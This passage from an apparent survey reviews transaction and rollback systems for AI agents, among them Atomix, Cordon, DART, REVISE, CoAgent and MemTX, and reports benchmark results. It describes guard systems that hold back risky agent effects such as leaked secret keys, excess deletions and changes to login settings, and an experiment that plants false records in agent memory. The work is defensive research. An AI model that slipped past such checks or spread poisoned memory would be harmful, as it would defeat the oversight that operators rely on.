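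In the shop with the misread euro prices, every shop price had to equal the product's cost plus a fixed margin. Updating the costs (task A) breaks this rule until the agent recomputes the prices (task B), so under Atomix's definition, A and B would belong to one unit. The label repair (task C) would be a separate unit, even though it happened in the same session.

The developer who connects Atomix to an agent declares these units. Atomix then takes each transaction through four stages:

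1. Record. Each tool has an adapter, a small piece of code that notes which resources a call reads and which it may change.
2. Seal. Once every call has returned or been cancelled, the orchestrator closes the list of reads and effects. If a later call tries to add to it, Atomix aborts the transaction.
3. Check. Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive, and then confirms that the data the agent read is still current.
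4. Settle or abort. Atomix either makes all the effects final or takes back what it can.

A transaction must be sealed before Atomix checks it for conflicts with other transactions, because its list of resources can still grow until then.

The same stages let an agent try several plans at once. Each plan runs as its own transaction, and the orchestrator settles the one it chooses and aborts the others.

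### When each effect takes place

Atomix handles an effect according to whether someone can reverse it and whether it can wait.

| Kind of effect | Example | Before the transaction settles | If it settles | If it aborts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Hotel booking | The call runs at once and the agent gets the real confirmation | The booking stands | Atomix cancels the booking |
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | The call waits and the agent gets a notice that it is staged | The call runs | Atomix drops the call |
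| Irreversible | Confirmation email | The call waits and the agent gets a notice that it is queued | The email goes out | Atomix drops the email |

Atomix cancels completed bookings in reverse order, as a saga does, and reports any cancellation fee to a human operator as unresolved residue. As in a saga, other people may see a booking and act on it before the transaction settles.

Atomix, like sagas, has trouble with transactions that contain two irreversible effects. It releases them one after the other, so a bank transfer may go through while an email keeps failing. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects went out. Mohammadi and colleagues say that no software above the tools can prevent such partial completion, and Trofimov and Novikov (2026) reach the same conclusion in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*. The tools would have to let a caller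 prepare both actions and then confirm them together, which most email servers and web services don't support.

### Waiting for earlier work: the frontier

Transactions that run at the same time may touch the same record, so Atomix needs an order for settling them. It gives their operations increasing numbers called epochs. The epoch of a transaction *T*, written *e(T)*, is the highest number among its reads and effects.

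Each resource *r* also has a number, its frontier. The orchestrator may raise *frontier(r)* to *e* only after every transaction that touches *r* and has an epoch below *e* has settled or aborted. *T* may settle only if

*frontier(r)* ≥ *e(T)* for every resource *r* that *T* read or may change.

Suppose two agents work on the same customer order. Transaction T3, with epoch 3, cancels the order. Transaction T5, with epoch 5, changes the delivery address. Both changes are bufferable, so neither takes effect before its transaction settles. Atomix keeps a version number for the order and increases it whenever a transaction that changes the order settles.

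| Event | Frontier | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3 and T5 read the order | 3 | 7 | Atomix notes that both saw version 7 |
| T5 finishes first and asks to settle | 3 | 7 | T5 waits, because 3 is less than 5 |
| T3 asks to settle | 3 | 8 | T3 settles and cancels the order |
| The orchestrator raises the frontier | 5 | 8 | T5 has reached its turn |
| Atomix checks what T5 read | 5 | 8 | T5 aborts and tries again, because it saw version 7 |

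On its second attempt, T5's agent sees that the order no longer exists. If T3 had aborted instead, the version would have stayed at 7 and T5 could have changed the address. With the frontier alone, T5 would have waited its turn and then changed the address on a cancelled order.

The version check may miss reads of an effect that is later undone. If the cancellation were a reversible effect, it would run at once, and T5 could read "cancelled" before T3 aborted and restored the order. The version would still be 7, because it goes up only when a transaction settles, so T5 could settle even though it relied on a cancellation that had been undone. Mohammadi and colleagues write that Atomix prevents such reads between its own transactions, but their published pseudocode does not appear to cover this case.

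In one test of Atomix, four agents tried to cancel and modify the same orders. When each call locked the order only while it ran, an average of 4.9 conflicting changes got through per run. Atomix let none through in 100 runs, but without its version check it let through about as many as the per-call locks. Locking the order for the whole workflow also prevented every conflict, but tasks waited 112 milliseconds on average, and 45 milliseconds even when the agents worked on different orders. Atomix keeps a separate frontier for each resource, so agents working on different orders did not wait for one another.

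### What happened when tool calls failed

The main recovery test used retail customer-service tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. Mohammadi and colleagues made tool calls fail at random and counted a task as a clean success only if the agent completed it without leaving residue, duplicate effects or failed compensations. They compared Atomix with simplified versions of seven other methods, four of which are shown in the table.

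| Method | No faults (10 tasks) | 10% of calls fail (30 tasks) | 30% of calls fail (30 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Checkpoint replay | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Saga-style compensation | 60% | 37% | 7% |
| Locks, a log and rollback | 60% | 33% | 3% |
| No transactions | 50% | 27% | 0% |

At the 30% rate, the three methods not shown scored between 3% and 7%. Checkpoint replay, which restores the workflow's saved state and runs it again, was statistically tied with Atomix, with 16 successes to Atomix's 17. The two were also statistically tied in a larger comparison at the 10% rate, where checkpoint replay succeeded in 61 of 114 runs and Atomix in 67 of 114.

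The gap between Atomix and the other methods was smaller in some tests. On WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, combining locks, a log and rollback reached 48% at the 30% fault rate, against 57% for Atomix. The gap also depended on the pattern of faults. When failures on τ-bench came in bursts of three, at an overall rate of about 12%, Atomix succeeded in 20 of 30 tasks and an agent without transactions succeeded in 18.

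The injected faults simulate unreliable tools. A call might fail before doing anything, time out, arrive twice, or succeed but lose the reply, and a compensation might fail too. The lost reply is the hardest for an agent to handle because the agent cannot tell whether the action took place. Mohammadi and colleagues chose the fault rates to stress the systems and do not present them as typical of real services. None of the faults simulates a bad decision, such as reading euros as dollars.

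Another test measured whether Atomix holds back messages from transactions that abort. The researchers connected the agent to a real message service and aborted 500 transactions, 100 for each of five reasons, such as a failed tool or outdated data. Atomix released none of the 500 messages, while Saga-style compensation released 400 and checkpoint replay released 200. Every method delivered all 500 messages from a matching set of valid transactions, so Atomix was not simply blocking everything.

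Two older methods also released none of the invalid messages, but they needed about 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. In a final test that combined faults, shared orders and confirmation messages, 65% of Atomix's runs were clean at the 30% fault rate, compared with 62% or 63% for three other methods. That difference could be due to chance. Much of the case for Atomix is therefore that it gets similar results with less waiting, less rejected work or less code per tool.

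### Cordon: checking a whole task before releasing anything

Cordon uses a larger unit, one task that a user has delegated. The task may take several turns and include retries, but a new task or a change in what the agent is allowed to do starts a new transaction. The unit is easier to identify because it follows the user's request, but it also groups unrelated work if the request includes it. If a user asks an agent to update the costs and repair a label, a problem with the costs could hold up the label repair.

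*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats each task as one transaction because some problems are invisible in any single tool call. In one example, an agent investigating a system outage reads logs that happen to contain a secret access key, summarizes them, writes a note on the fix and prepares a Slack message to the engineers on duty. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the summary may carry the key into the message.

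To catch this, Cordon keeps a lineage graph, which records the earlier results from which the agent derived each result, file change and message. Here the graph links the log to the summary and the summary to the message. Cordon treats the message as derived from a secret even if the agent has reworded the text and a search for the key would find nothing.

While the agent works, Cordon writes its file changes to a private copy. The agent sees the changed files when it reads them again, but nobody else does. Messages and other external actions go into an outbox. At the end of the task, Cordon checks the lineage, the file changes, the outbox and the agent's permissions together. It then either copies the changes to the real files and releases the messages, or discards both. It can also ask a person to approve a particular action.

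Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each contained a risky effect. An unprotected agent carried out the effect every time. Defenses modeled on existing tools, such as filters on individual calls, stopped 14 of the effects, detected 5 only afterward and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. In one case, a cleanup command stayed inside its permitted folder but would have deleted more files than the policy allowed. In another, a routine-looking helper command tried to change remote login settings.

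The perfect score calls for some caution, because Chen and colleagues built the workflows themselves around five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address. It shows that Cordon can enforce those rules across several steps, but not how many unforeseen problems it would catch. Cordon did not seem to lower the agent's scores on ordinary tasks. The agent scored 90% on part of τ-bench with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and it scored 100% both with and without Cordon on part of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

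They also tested rollback in 15 trials using five scripted failures. After Cordon undid the failed step, the work could continue in all 15. A plain Git reset left behind new files that Git was not tracking, and the work could not continue in any trial. Deleting those files as well allowed the work to continue in 12 trials, but Git still did not restore some file permissions.

In the 45 risky workflows, waiting for a person to approve the risky actions lengthened the average task by about 23%, from 25.6 seconds without Cordon to 31.4 seconds. When the person rejected the actions, tasks averaged 23.6 seconds because the agent stopped sooner.

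### Thinking first and checking at the end

Locking data while an agent reasons makes everyone else wait, but unlocked data may change before the agent acts on it. In *When AI Agents Commit*, He and Yu (2026) propose separating the long reasoning from a short final check. They call the guarantee they want Cognitive Serializability.

Suppose an agent is ordering parts. It reads the stock level, the supplier's certificate, the spending policy and a manager's approval. Trusted software records everything the agent sees, but the agent holds no database locks while it reasons. When the agent proposes an order, the software seals the proposal together with those records. A short database transaction then locks the relevant data, checks that all the inputs are still valid and writes the order and a receipt.

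If the check fails, there is no order to undo, because the agent had only proposed one. The agent must wait for the receipt before it treats the order as placed. Otherwise, it could tell a colleague about an order that the database had rejected.

Checking that the content is unchanged is not enough for information outside the database. A supplier's certificate may contain the same text after its issuer has withdrawn it. He and Yu therefore require a guarantee, such as a promise from the issuer, that the certificate will stay valid until the order is final. Few outside services are likely to offer such a guarantee today.

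The strict version of the check rejects a proposal if any input has changed. A looser version accepts the proposal if it is still allowed under all the current values together. For example, a company might have $20,000 of unpaid orders, a limit of $100,000 and a proposed order for $60,000. The order is still allowed if unpaid orders rise to $35,000, because the total is $95,000. It is also allowed if the limit falls to $80,000 while unpaid orders stay at $20,000. If both changes happen, the total of $95,000 exceeds the new limit, which checking each change separately would miss.

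In experiments, the final check added an average of 3.2 milliseconds, while the simulated reasoning delays were about 1.4 seconds. When outside information changed during 20% of transactions, the strict check accepted 80% of proposals and the looser one 93%.

He and Yu also report that their prototype gave the right answer in all 28 scripted test cases, but at least one of these results is doubtful. They list the looser check as correctly accepting an order of 60 on top of existing commitments of 45, under a limit of 80. The total of 105 exceeds that limit, and elsewhere in the paper they use the same numbers as an example of an order that the check should reject.

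Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how much safe work a strict check can block. They had another program change database records between an agent's read and its write. A check on the record's version number blocked 80% of actions that were still safe, while a check on the conditions that made the action safe blocked none. Both stopped every unsafe write that those conditions covered. In five further cases where the danger lay outside the listed conditions, the version check caught three and the condition check caught none. Both missed, for example, that a new job had started to use a file the agent was about to delete, because that information was in another table. The experiments did not include Atomix or He and Yu's prototype, but Atomix's version check and the strict check for Cognitive Serializability could reject safe work in the same way.

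### What people still have to get right

None of these systems finds the undo unit by itself, and other definitions have the same gap. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines the unit as a limited run of steps for one task. The run becomes final only if it meets the task's conditions and preserves all invariants, so somebody still has to supply the invariants. Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately leave the choice to the developer because they do not trust the agent to manage its own transactions. Their definition helps a developer who knows the invariant, but it helps less with a request such as "sort out the supplier accounts", where nobody has written down what must hold at the end.

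The adapters can also be wrong. Mohammadi and colleagues introduced errors into them and ran 200 trials for each kind of error. When an adapter listed too few resources, Atomix let through 66 violations of the invariant. When it put effects in the wrong class, 17 irreversible effects escaped. Listing too many resources caused no violations, but it can make unrelated work wait. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore recommend that an adapter start with a broad list if it does not yet know what a call will touch, then narrow the list once the result is in. They also provide tests for when two names refer to the same resource, but leave tools for finding other adapter errors to future work.

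Developers get little help from the tools' descriptions. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools that use the Model Context Protocol. About 26% had none of the standard labels for a tool's effects, and only 13% had a meaningful label for whether the tool could destroy something. The standard labels don't cover how to compensate for a call or whether it can be delayed, so somebody has to work this out for each tool.

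A transaction can also settle without error and still have the wrong content. When Mohammadi and colleagues submitted 22 transactions with invalid content, Atomix settled all 22. When they added a custom check before settlement, it stopped all 22. They say that judging content is outside Atomix's purpose and belongs in such a check. Chen and colleagues likewise say that Cordon does not try to guarantee that a task's results are correct. A check for leaked secrets or mass deletions, for instance, would have let the shop's wrong costs through.

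A mistake can also spread from one transaction to another, as the shop's did. *MemTX* (2026), a study of agent memory, found that protections limited to one transaction failed when an agent copied information into another transaction or retried there.

Finally, holding effects back delays work that needs them, and some effects cannot wait. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent that negotiates for its user has to send an offer before it can learn how the other side will respond. Mohammadi and colleagues limit the delay by keeping units small and by making transactions wait only for others that touch the same resources. They accept that work on a heavily used record will still queue, and that a hung agent can block the queue until the orchestrator stops waiting for it. Chen and colleagues hope to reduce the waiting in Cordon by reusing approvals.

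## Several agents on one project: undoing a task others have built on

Atomix and Cordon keep effects hidden or cancellable until a piece of work settles. Agents that share a software project often can't wait that long, because they start from each other's finished changes. By the time a change turns out to be wrong, other agents may already have built on it.

### The Django refactoring

The Django experiment by Mraz and colleagues shows how this happens. In Django, a "signal" lets one part of a program notify others that something has happened. Older versions let programmers pass an argument, "providing_args", when creating a signal to list the information it would carry. Each signal stored this list in an attribute of the same name.

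The plan for removing the argument has four tasks. T0 deletes the argument and the attribute from the definition of a signal. After T0 finishes, T1, T2 and T3 run in parallel, and each updates the code and tests in a different part of Django. A final step merges their work, runs all the tests and submits the result for review.

Every task reported success, but the merged project had two faults. One was in a test file that both T1 and T2 had edited. The plan assumed they would change different files, so nothing stopped them from both changing the same fixture (setup code that runs before a test). The merge replaced one agent's fixture with the other's. The tests still passed, but some ran with the wrong setup and may not have tested what they should.

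The other fault was in T2's part of Django, where debugging code still read the attribute that T0 had deleted. T2 ran after T0, as planned, and used the new definition correctly when creating signals. But the plan specified only this order, not that T2's code needed the attribute, so nobody noticed the problem until the final tests failed.

### What breaks if someone undoes only T0

Suppose the project's maintainers decide to keep the argument after all, and someone undoes only T0, restoring the old definition of a signal. The argument was optional in Django, so the code that T1, T2 and T3 updated would still run, but it no longer passes the list, so its signals would store an empty one. T2's debugging code would stop crashing because the attribute would exist again, but it would show these signals as carrying no information. The undo would therefore replace an error that the tests caught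 with one they could easily miss.

Undoing only T1 would cause a more obvious failure. The program would crash because the old code passes an argument that the new definition rejects. Restoring whole files to undo T1 would also delete T2's edits to the shared test file.

Two edits can also contradict each other when neither agent has seen the other's work. In another example from Mraz and colleagues, a refactoring agent finds no code that uses "providing_args" and deletes its definition, while a debugging agent sees the definition and adds code that uses it. The edits are in different files, so Git merges them without a conflict, but the program now uses a definition that no longer exists. Database researchers call this write skew.

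Undoing either edit would fix the program, so someone has to choose which one to keep. A cascading rollback wouldn't help with that choice, because each agent read the project as it was before the other's edit. In the database example, T2 had read a cost written by T1, which aborted.

### What better ordering can fix

The Django refactoring was one of four coding tasks in the experiment, all based on real GitHub issues. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 alternated as planner and worker, and the results are averages over five runs. Mraz and colleagues compared four ways of ordering the work:

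- Sequential: the agents work one at a time.
- Uncoordinated: the agents work in parallel and may start before earlier work is ready.
- Task-ordered: the agents work in parallel, but each task waits for the tasks that the plan puts before it.
- Conflict-ordered: tasks that read or change the same data also wait for each other.

More parallel work generally led to more errors from missing dependencies. Opus wrote better plans than Haiku, with fewer tasks and fewer of these errors. When Haiku wrote the plan, the error rate was about the same whichever model did the work, which suggests that stronger workers don't make up for a plan that omits a dependency.

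The value of ordering also depended on the task. On one issue that came with a diagnosis and a list of files to change, even uncoordinated agents fixed earlier mistakes as they went, and they finished up to 2.4 times as fast at about 26% lower cost. On two other issues, the planner had less information, and every plan was defective however the agents ordered the work. On the Django task, the plan repaired by adding the missing dependencies succeeded with both models. It was 1.23 times as fast as working in sequence and used a similar number of tokens.

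### Recording what each task reads and writes

Mraz and colleagues want the orchestrator to find such dependencies by recording each task's footprint, which is everything the task reads and writes in its own context, the orchestrator and external systems. Two tasks conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes. This test would catch both the shared fixture and the two contradictory edits.

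Their nested identifiers would label each sub-agent's work separately. For example, if T1 has the identifier 1 and starts a sub-agent to update the tests, that sub-agent could work under 1.1. The orchestrator could then undo everything labeled 1.1 and keep the rest of T1's work.

Undoing a task also undoes the tasks that read its writes, so the footprints determine how far an undo spreads. Undoing T3 would affect only T3. Undoing T0 would also undo T1, T2 and T3, because all three read the new definition of a signal.

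The size of the undo unit therefore depends on how precisely the orchestrator records reads. If it records them by file, an edit that fixes a typo in a comment is linked to every task that later opens the file. Mraz and colleagues leave open whether to track files, functions or the behavior that code guarantees to its callers. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) argues that agents should also declare their assumptions, because current systems often synchronize files but not the assumptions behind them. T2 could have declared the assumption that signals would keep the attribute, and the orchestrator could have compared this with T0's deletion.

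### Refusing to undo work that others have used

Undoing every task that read a result can lead to undoing many more. The recovery system in *DART* instead does not undo a subtask by itself if finished work depends on it.

In its main example, one subtask checks three people's calendars and proposes meeting times, and another picks a time and sends invitations. The first subtask then turns out to have used outdated calendar data. The software could easily restore that subtask and run it again, but the invitations might then be for a time that is no longer among the proposals.

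DART allows a local rollback, which restores only the failed subtask, if all of these conditions hold:

1. DART can identify exactly which subtask failed.
2. The subtask has a usable checkpoint.
3. Restoring the checkpoint repeats only work within that subtask.
4. No settled subtask has used the failed subtask's output.
5. The rollback does not cross an effect that the developer's rules say must stay.

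For the fourth condition, let *W*(*p*) be everything that subtask *p* writes and *R*(*q*) everything that subtask *q* reads. Then *q* depends on *p* if

*W*(*p*) ∩ *R*(*q*) ≠ ∅,

meaning that *q* read at least one thing that *p* wrote. If *q* has settled, DART refuses to roll back *p* alone.

DART can save a checkpoint at the start of a subtask and at later points that a person has reviewed. A later point must meet four conditions. It must belong to one identifiable subtask (decidable), and that subtask must have a complete result to hand over (closed). Restarting there must not repeat any other subtask's work (separable), and the rules on effects must allow the rollback (controllable). DART restores the newest checkpoint that passes every test. If none does, it reruns the whole task.

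The paper proves that a system can't guarantee a valid result if it rolls back *p* and leaves a settled *q* in place. But the proof also allows for undoing *q* or compensating for it, so refusal is only one of the sound options. The paper calls a complete rerun safe, but in the meeting example a rerun would send a second set of invitations unless someone cancelled the first.

The main experiments covered agents that planned routes, filled in schedules and diagnosed faults. In 21 cases, the failure came after the agent had made progress that the recovery had to preserve. Going back to the start of the failed subtask never worked in these cases, while DART and a complete rerun always did. DART repeated a median of one or two actions, depending on the type of work, compared with 16.5 to 29 for the rerun. For simpler failures, DART did about as well as other local rollbacks.

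In an audit of 47 recovery decisions, DART allowed 35 rollbacks and blocked 12. It blocked five because settled work depended on the failed subtask, and seven because of the rules on effects. The researchers judged safety by rules they wrote before the tests, without independent reviewers, and found that every allowed rollback was safe and every blocked one would have been unsafe. When they turned off the check for settled work in one scheduling case, the rollback invalidated two finished subtasks.

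DART needs a developer to define the agent's possible states and review the points where it may restart. *AgentRewind* notes that this makes it less suitable for open-ended work. DART also responds only to visible failures, such as a timeout or missing input, so the misread euro prices in the shop would not have triggered it.

### Going back to the earliest conflict

The method from Zhai and colleagues is for users who change their request while the agent is working. It treats the run as one sequence of actions, *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>n</sub>. Let *S* be the request including the change. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with *S*. If this is action number *i*, the agent returns to the point just before it:

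*k* = *i* − 1.

It reverses or compensates for everything after that point where it can, and then makes a new plan. Zhai and colleagues prove that this choice has the lowest total cost of compensation and discarded work, under three assumptions:

- The work up to a given point fits the new request exactly when every compensable or irreversible action in it does.
- Going back further never makes compensation cheaper.
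- Going back further never discards less work.

The proof is that stopping any later would leave the conflicting action in place, and going back any further could only undo more work.

The first assumption matters a great deal for code because editing a file is reversible, so the rule does not check file edits for conflicts. In the Django project, it would find nothing to undo before the final step submitted the work for review. The agent would have to correct the files without a rollback.

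Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event. The table shows each method's averages over 144 runs with agents using DeepSeek-V3. A separate instance of DeepSeek's model rated each result's quality from 1 to 5.

| Response to the changed request | Quality | Actions discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Agent knew about the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
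| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Return to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Tell the agent, but undo nothing | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 |

The small difference in quality between restarting and returning to the earliest conflict could be due to chance. Restarting discarded 14.6 times as many actions, but returning to the earliest conflict used about 17% more tokens overall.

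The test also suited the method, because the change always arrived immediately after the first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted it, so there was almost nothing after the conflict to discard. In simulations without a real language model, the method discarded about 2.1 actions when changes arrived at the very end, compared with 7.7 for a restart. Weaker models also benefited less. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the method scored 2.07, about the same as ignoring the change (2.08), while a restart scored 2.48.

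### Keeping later work that is still valid

Rolling back along a single sequence can discard work unrelated to the conflict. *REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a dependency graph to keep such work, even if it came after the conflict.

REVISE gives each piece of shared data a version number and records which parts of it each step reads. It also records values that determined which step the agent took next. If a user changes the budget in a plan, a step that read the budget is no longer valid, but a step that read only the date may be. For a completed or running step *x*, the rule is

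reuse(*x*) ⇒ valid(*x*) and effectSafe(*x*).

A step is valid if nothing it read has changed since it started and all the steps it builds on are still current. It is "effect-safe" if the agent still has permission for any outside effect the step would release. If REVISE can't establish that a step is both valid and effect-safe, it repeats the step or stops.

When a change arrives, REVISE follows the graph from the changed data to every affected step. It cancels affected steps that are running, doesn't start those that are waiting, and repeats completed ones if the new version of the task still needs them. Unaffected steps can continue or keep their results. REVISE checks everything again before settling, because a running step might read outdated data after the first check.

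REVISE has to repeat more work when records are missing. In one test, it repeated 50% of the active work with complete records, 82% with half of them missing, and 100% with none.

Qi and colleagues ran 15,939 tests, and every run matched the result expected for the latest version of the request, with no outdated output or effect. About 15,000 of these were load tests, and 300 used deliberately difficult timing, such as a change arriving just as a step settled. The next table shows average model calls and median times for a ten-step LangGraph application using the model Qwen3-14B.

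| Method | Model calls | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Full restart | 10.0 | 719 ms |
| Repeat everything after the earliest conflict | 7.8 | 711 ms |
| REVISE | 4.4 | 669 ms |

REVISE made 56% fewer calls than a restart and 44% fewer than repeating everything after the earliest conflict, but it took only about 6% less time than the second method. Removing a call doesn't make a task finish sooner if another call is still running in parallel.

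It is less clear how often real work has separate parts to save. Qi and colleagues examined 30 messages that users sent to coding agents while the agents were busy, and judged that 20 changed the request. Only 6 of those 20 appeared to leave an independent part of the work untouched. In 10, the agent would mainly have had to redo everything after some point, so the simpler method would have done about as well. Qi and colleagues did not choose the sample to estimate how common each case is.

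### The same project under each rule

Suppose an agent organizes a workshop in four tasks. It writes the program, books a room, orders lunch for delivery to that room, and makes slides from the program. After all four tasks have settled, the user says that the room must have step-free access, which the booked room lacks.

| Rule | What the agent undoes or repeats | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Undo the task and everything that read its output (Mraz and colleagues) | Room, lunch | Program, slides |
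| Refuse a local rollback (DART) | All four tasks | Nothing |
| Return to the earliest conflict (Zhai and colleagues) | Room, lunch, slides | Program |
| Keep work that is still valid (REVISE) | Room, lunch | Program, slides |

DART is designed for failures rather than changed requests, so the table treats the unsuitable booking as a failure. DART can't undo the booking alone because the settled lunch order uses the room's address. If the agent hadn't ordered lunch yet, DART could have undone only the booking, provided its rules allowed cancellation. The earliest-conflict rule would still have discarded the slides, only because the agent made them after booking the room.

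REVISE keeps the slides only if its records show that they don't depend on the room. If the agent had the booking confirmation in its context while making the slides, a coarse record would count the confirmation as something the agent had read, and REVISE would redo the slides too. If the room is nonrefundable, no rule can recover the payment.

### When to repair forward

The simplest solution for the lunch is to ask the caterer to deliver it to the new room, but none of these rules includes that option. This is called repairing forward, which means that the agent corrects the affected work without first restoring an earlier state.

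Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, built a system around this idea. In their main example, agent A repairs services running a faulty version of some software while agent B creates a trial copy of one service. B reads the version number before A corrects it, and A lists the services before B's copy exists. Both agents report success, but the copy runs the faulty version.

CoAgent puts the agents in a fixed order before they start, in this case A before B. When A changes something that B has read, CoAgent notifies B, and B decides whether the change matters. Here, B corrected the version with one tool call and kept everything else. The repair took 6.4 seconds after A's change, compared with about 29 seconds when B had to abort and start again.

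CoAgent still uses rollback when two agents' changes take effect in the wrong order. Before each write, it prepares a way to reverse that write, so it can undo the writes and reapply them in the right order. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email, must wait until every agent earlier in the order has finished.

Lyu and colleagues tested ten pairs of conflicting tasks, ten times each. CoAgent was about 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in sequence and used 15% more tokens. Aborting and retrying was slower than running them in sequence and used 83% more tokens. Without any coordination, only 13% of runs were correct. In 5 of CoAgent's 100 runs, an agent received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered. CoAgent's guarantee of a correct result depends on agents making this judgment correctly.

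The experiments by Zhai and colleagues also suggest when rollback helps. When the user only added a requirement, telling the agent without undoing anything scored 3.63, and returning to the earliest conflict scored 3.60. When the user imposed a new limit, such as a lower budget, telling the agent scored 1.92 and rolling back scored 2.72. Earlier actions are often still acceptable after an addition, but a new limit can make a booking or payment wrong. When all the available tools were reversible, both methods scored 3.70.

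Forward repair is riskier when nobody has told the agent what is wrong. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs. In 34 of them, the agents tried to respond to a problem, usually with a retry or a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the faulty state, and only 4 removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind the problem. In 68 runs, information that contradicted the error was available before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7 of those runs. Because all 95 runs failed, they don't show how often agents repair their work successfully.

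Agents can also try a repair first and roll back if it doesn't work. *HerAgent* (2026) does this when it installs the software a coding project needs. It divides the installation into blocks and saves a checkpoint after each successful one. If a block fails, the agent tries to fix it in place. It then adds any successful fix to the block's script and reruns the script from the previous checkpoint, to make sure the fix doesn't depend on leftovers from failed attempts. If the agent uses up its allowed attempts, it looks for the cause in an earlier block and rolls back to that block.

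In the Django project, the deleted attribute is a good candidate for forward repair. The failed test shows which code still uses the attribute, and changing that code leaves T0, T1 and T3 alone. The overwritten fixture is harder because no test failed. Someone has to notice the overlap, recover the lost fixture from the version the agent saved before the merge, and give each set of tests its own fixture. This repair depends on that saved version but doesn't roll back the project.

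## Errors in shared memory

Forward repair depends on finding everything an error has affected. This is hardest when the error is in a persistent memory store, because agents read the store in later sessions and write their own conclusions back into it.

Suppose that in the shop with the misread euro prices, the second agent ordered stock and saved a plan to reorder the same quantity every month. The first agent also wrote a summary of the shop's suppliers that described this supplier as billing in dollars. Deleting the note would not correct the summary, which would still mislead any agent that read it. Nor would it correct the quantity in the plan or cancel the order already with the supplier.

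Old records can also gain influence over time. Ding and colleagues point out that a months-old summary may override newer evidence because a search ranks it higher, and that an agent may repeat a procedure that worked once even though it no longer fits the situation. One of the five invariants they propose for agents with lasting memory is that deletion of a record must extend to whatever the agents derived from it.

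### How an agent fills a store with its own errors

An agent that reads a false record may write the same claim back to the store, so that copies build up. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a store of ten records about an invented company. The researchers planted a false figure in nine of them, differing from the true one by a single digit. At each of 150 steps, the software picked eight records at random, the agent answered a plain question about the figure, and the software added the answer to the store. Nothing warned the agent that records might be wrong, and no records were removed. The agent wrote all the later false records in good faith.

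Five models, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, each ran 44 times. In 173 of the 220 runs, most of the store, typically about 95%, was false at the end. In 39 runs the false content largely disappeared without intervention, and the other 8 runs ended in between.

Runs that start with similar errors can diverge early. In two runs of Gemma 3 27B, seven of the first eight records the agent saw were false. In one run, the agent gave the true figure anyway, wrote it in 148 of the 150 steps, and finished with a store that was 7% false. In the other, it copied the false figure, never wrote the true one, and finished with a store that was 99.4% false. Deleting the nine planted records from that second store would hardly help, because 150 of the remaining 151 records would still be false.

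A store that starts out mostly true can still end up mostly false. When only one of the ten starting records was false, this happened to Gemma's store in half of the runs. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the same problem, though it is now well behind the best models. With nine false records at the start, its store ended mostly false in all 20 runs.

Chen and colleagues also tried some remedies, including a filter that admitted new records only if they agreed with the majority. In a store that was already mostly false, the filter rejected corrections and pushed the false share to about 99% for every model. Adding 15 verified records worked better, especially at the start. Without them, 47% of runs ended with a mostly false store, compared with 20% when the records were added at the start and 40% when they were added at the end. These percentages come from three runs per model, but the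 order was the same in a larger test with 44.

The experiment's setup limits how far its results apply to real agents. The agent answered the same question repeatedly, and the store never replaced or deleted a record. The results also depend on the software choosing records at random. When it instead picked the records most similar to the question, the share of runs in which the store ended mostly false fell from 53% to 3% for stores that began 10% false, but rose from 93% to 100% for stores that began 90% false. Models also copied less when they knew something about the subject. When they were asked about real capital cities and every record gave the same wrong answer, they repeated the error 71% of the time for the least familiar facts and 41% for the most familiar. Chen and colleagues do not claim to know how often deployed stores become mostly false in this way.

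### MemTX: different repairs for different records

*MemTX* describes a memory system that keeps a history for each record, including its source, its type and the records from which the agent derived it. A new record starts as tentative, and other agents normally cannot see it until it passes four checks:

1. The agent is confident enough in the record, or it comes from a highly trusted source.
2. The record is valid at the current time.
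3. It does not contradict an existing record, or it comes from a more trusted source and the existing record is not newer.
4. None of the records behind it is awaiting withdrawal.

The system also blocks irreversible tool calls until certain tentative records are settled, so an agent cannot send a refund based on a draft record.

The shop's note would probably have passed. The agent was confident, and no other record contradicted it. When someone found the mistake the next day, they would have to revoke the note, and MemTX would then follow its recorded derivations and treat each type of descendant differently:

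- It revokes beliefs permanently. In the shop, this would include a second note saying that the budget covers 300 units.
- It quarantines summaries, profiles, search-index entries and shared copies, so that agents cannot use them until someone rebuilds them from sound sources. The supplier summary may contain nine correct facts besides the wrong currency, and rebuilding it keeps those.
- It marks tool actions for compensation if the tool is reversible, and otherwise logs them as leaked effects. The cost updates would go in the first group and the emails in the second.

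MemTX records that a compensation is due but does not carry it out. It also gives each tool a fixed label, so it cannot represent an order that the shop can cancel only until the supplier ships it.

The researchers compared MemTX with eight other methods on 60 cases that contained a trap, such as an outdated update, and 30 ordinary cases. MemTX came first with four of the five models, succeeding in 81% to 96% of cases. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model, it succeeded in 76%. A modified version of Cordon that could also revoke derived records succeeded in 78%, a statistical tie. In 24 refund scenarios, wrong beliefs never led to an irreversible action with MemTX, but they did in 17% to 25% of scenarios with the modified Cordon. The researchers built the tests and reimplemented the other methods themselves, so the margins may be smaller elsewhere.

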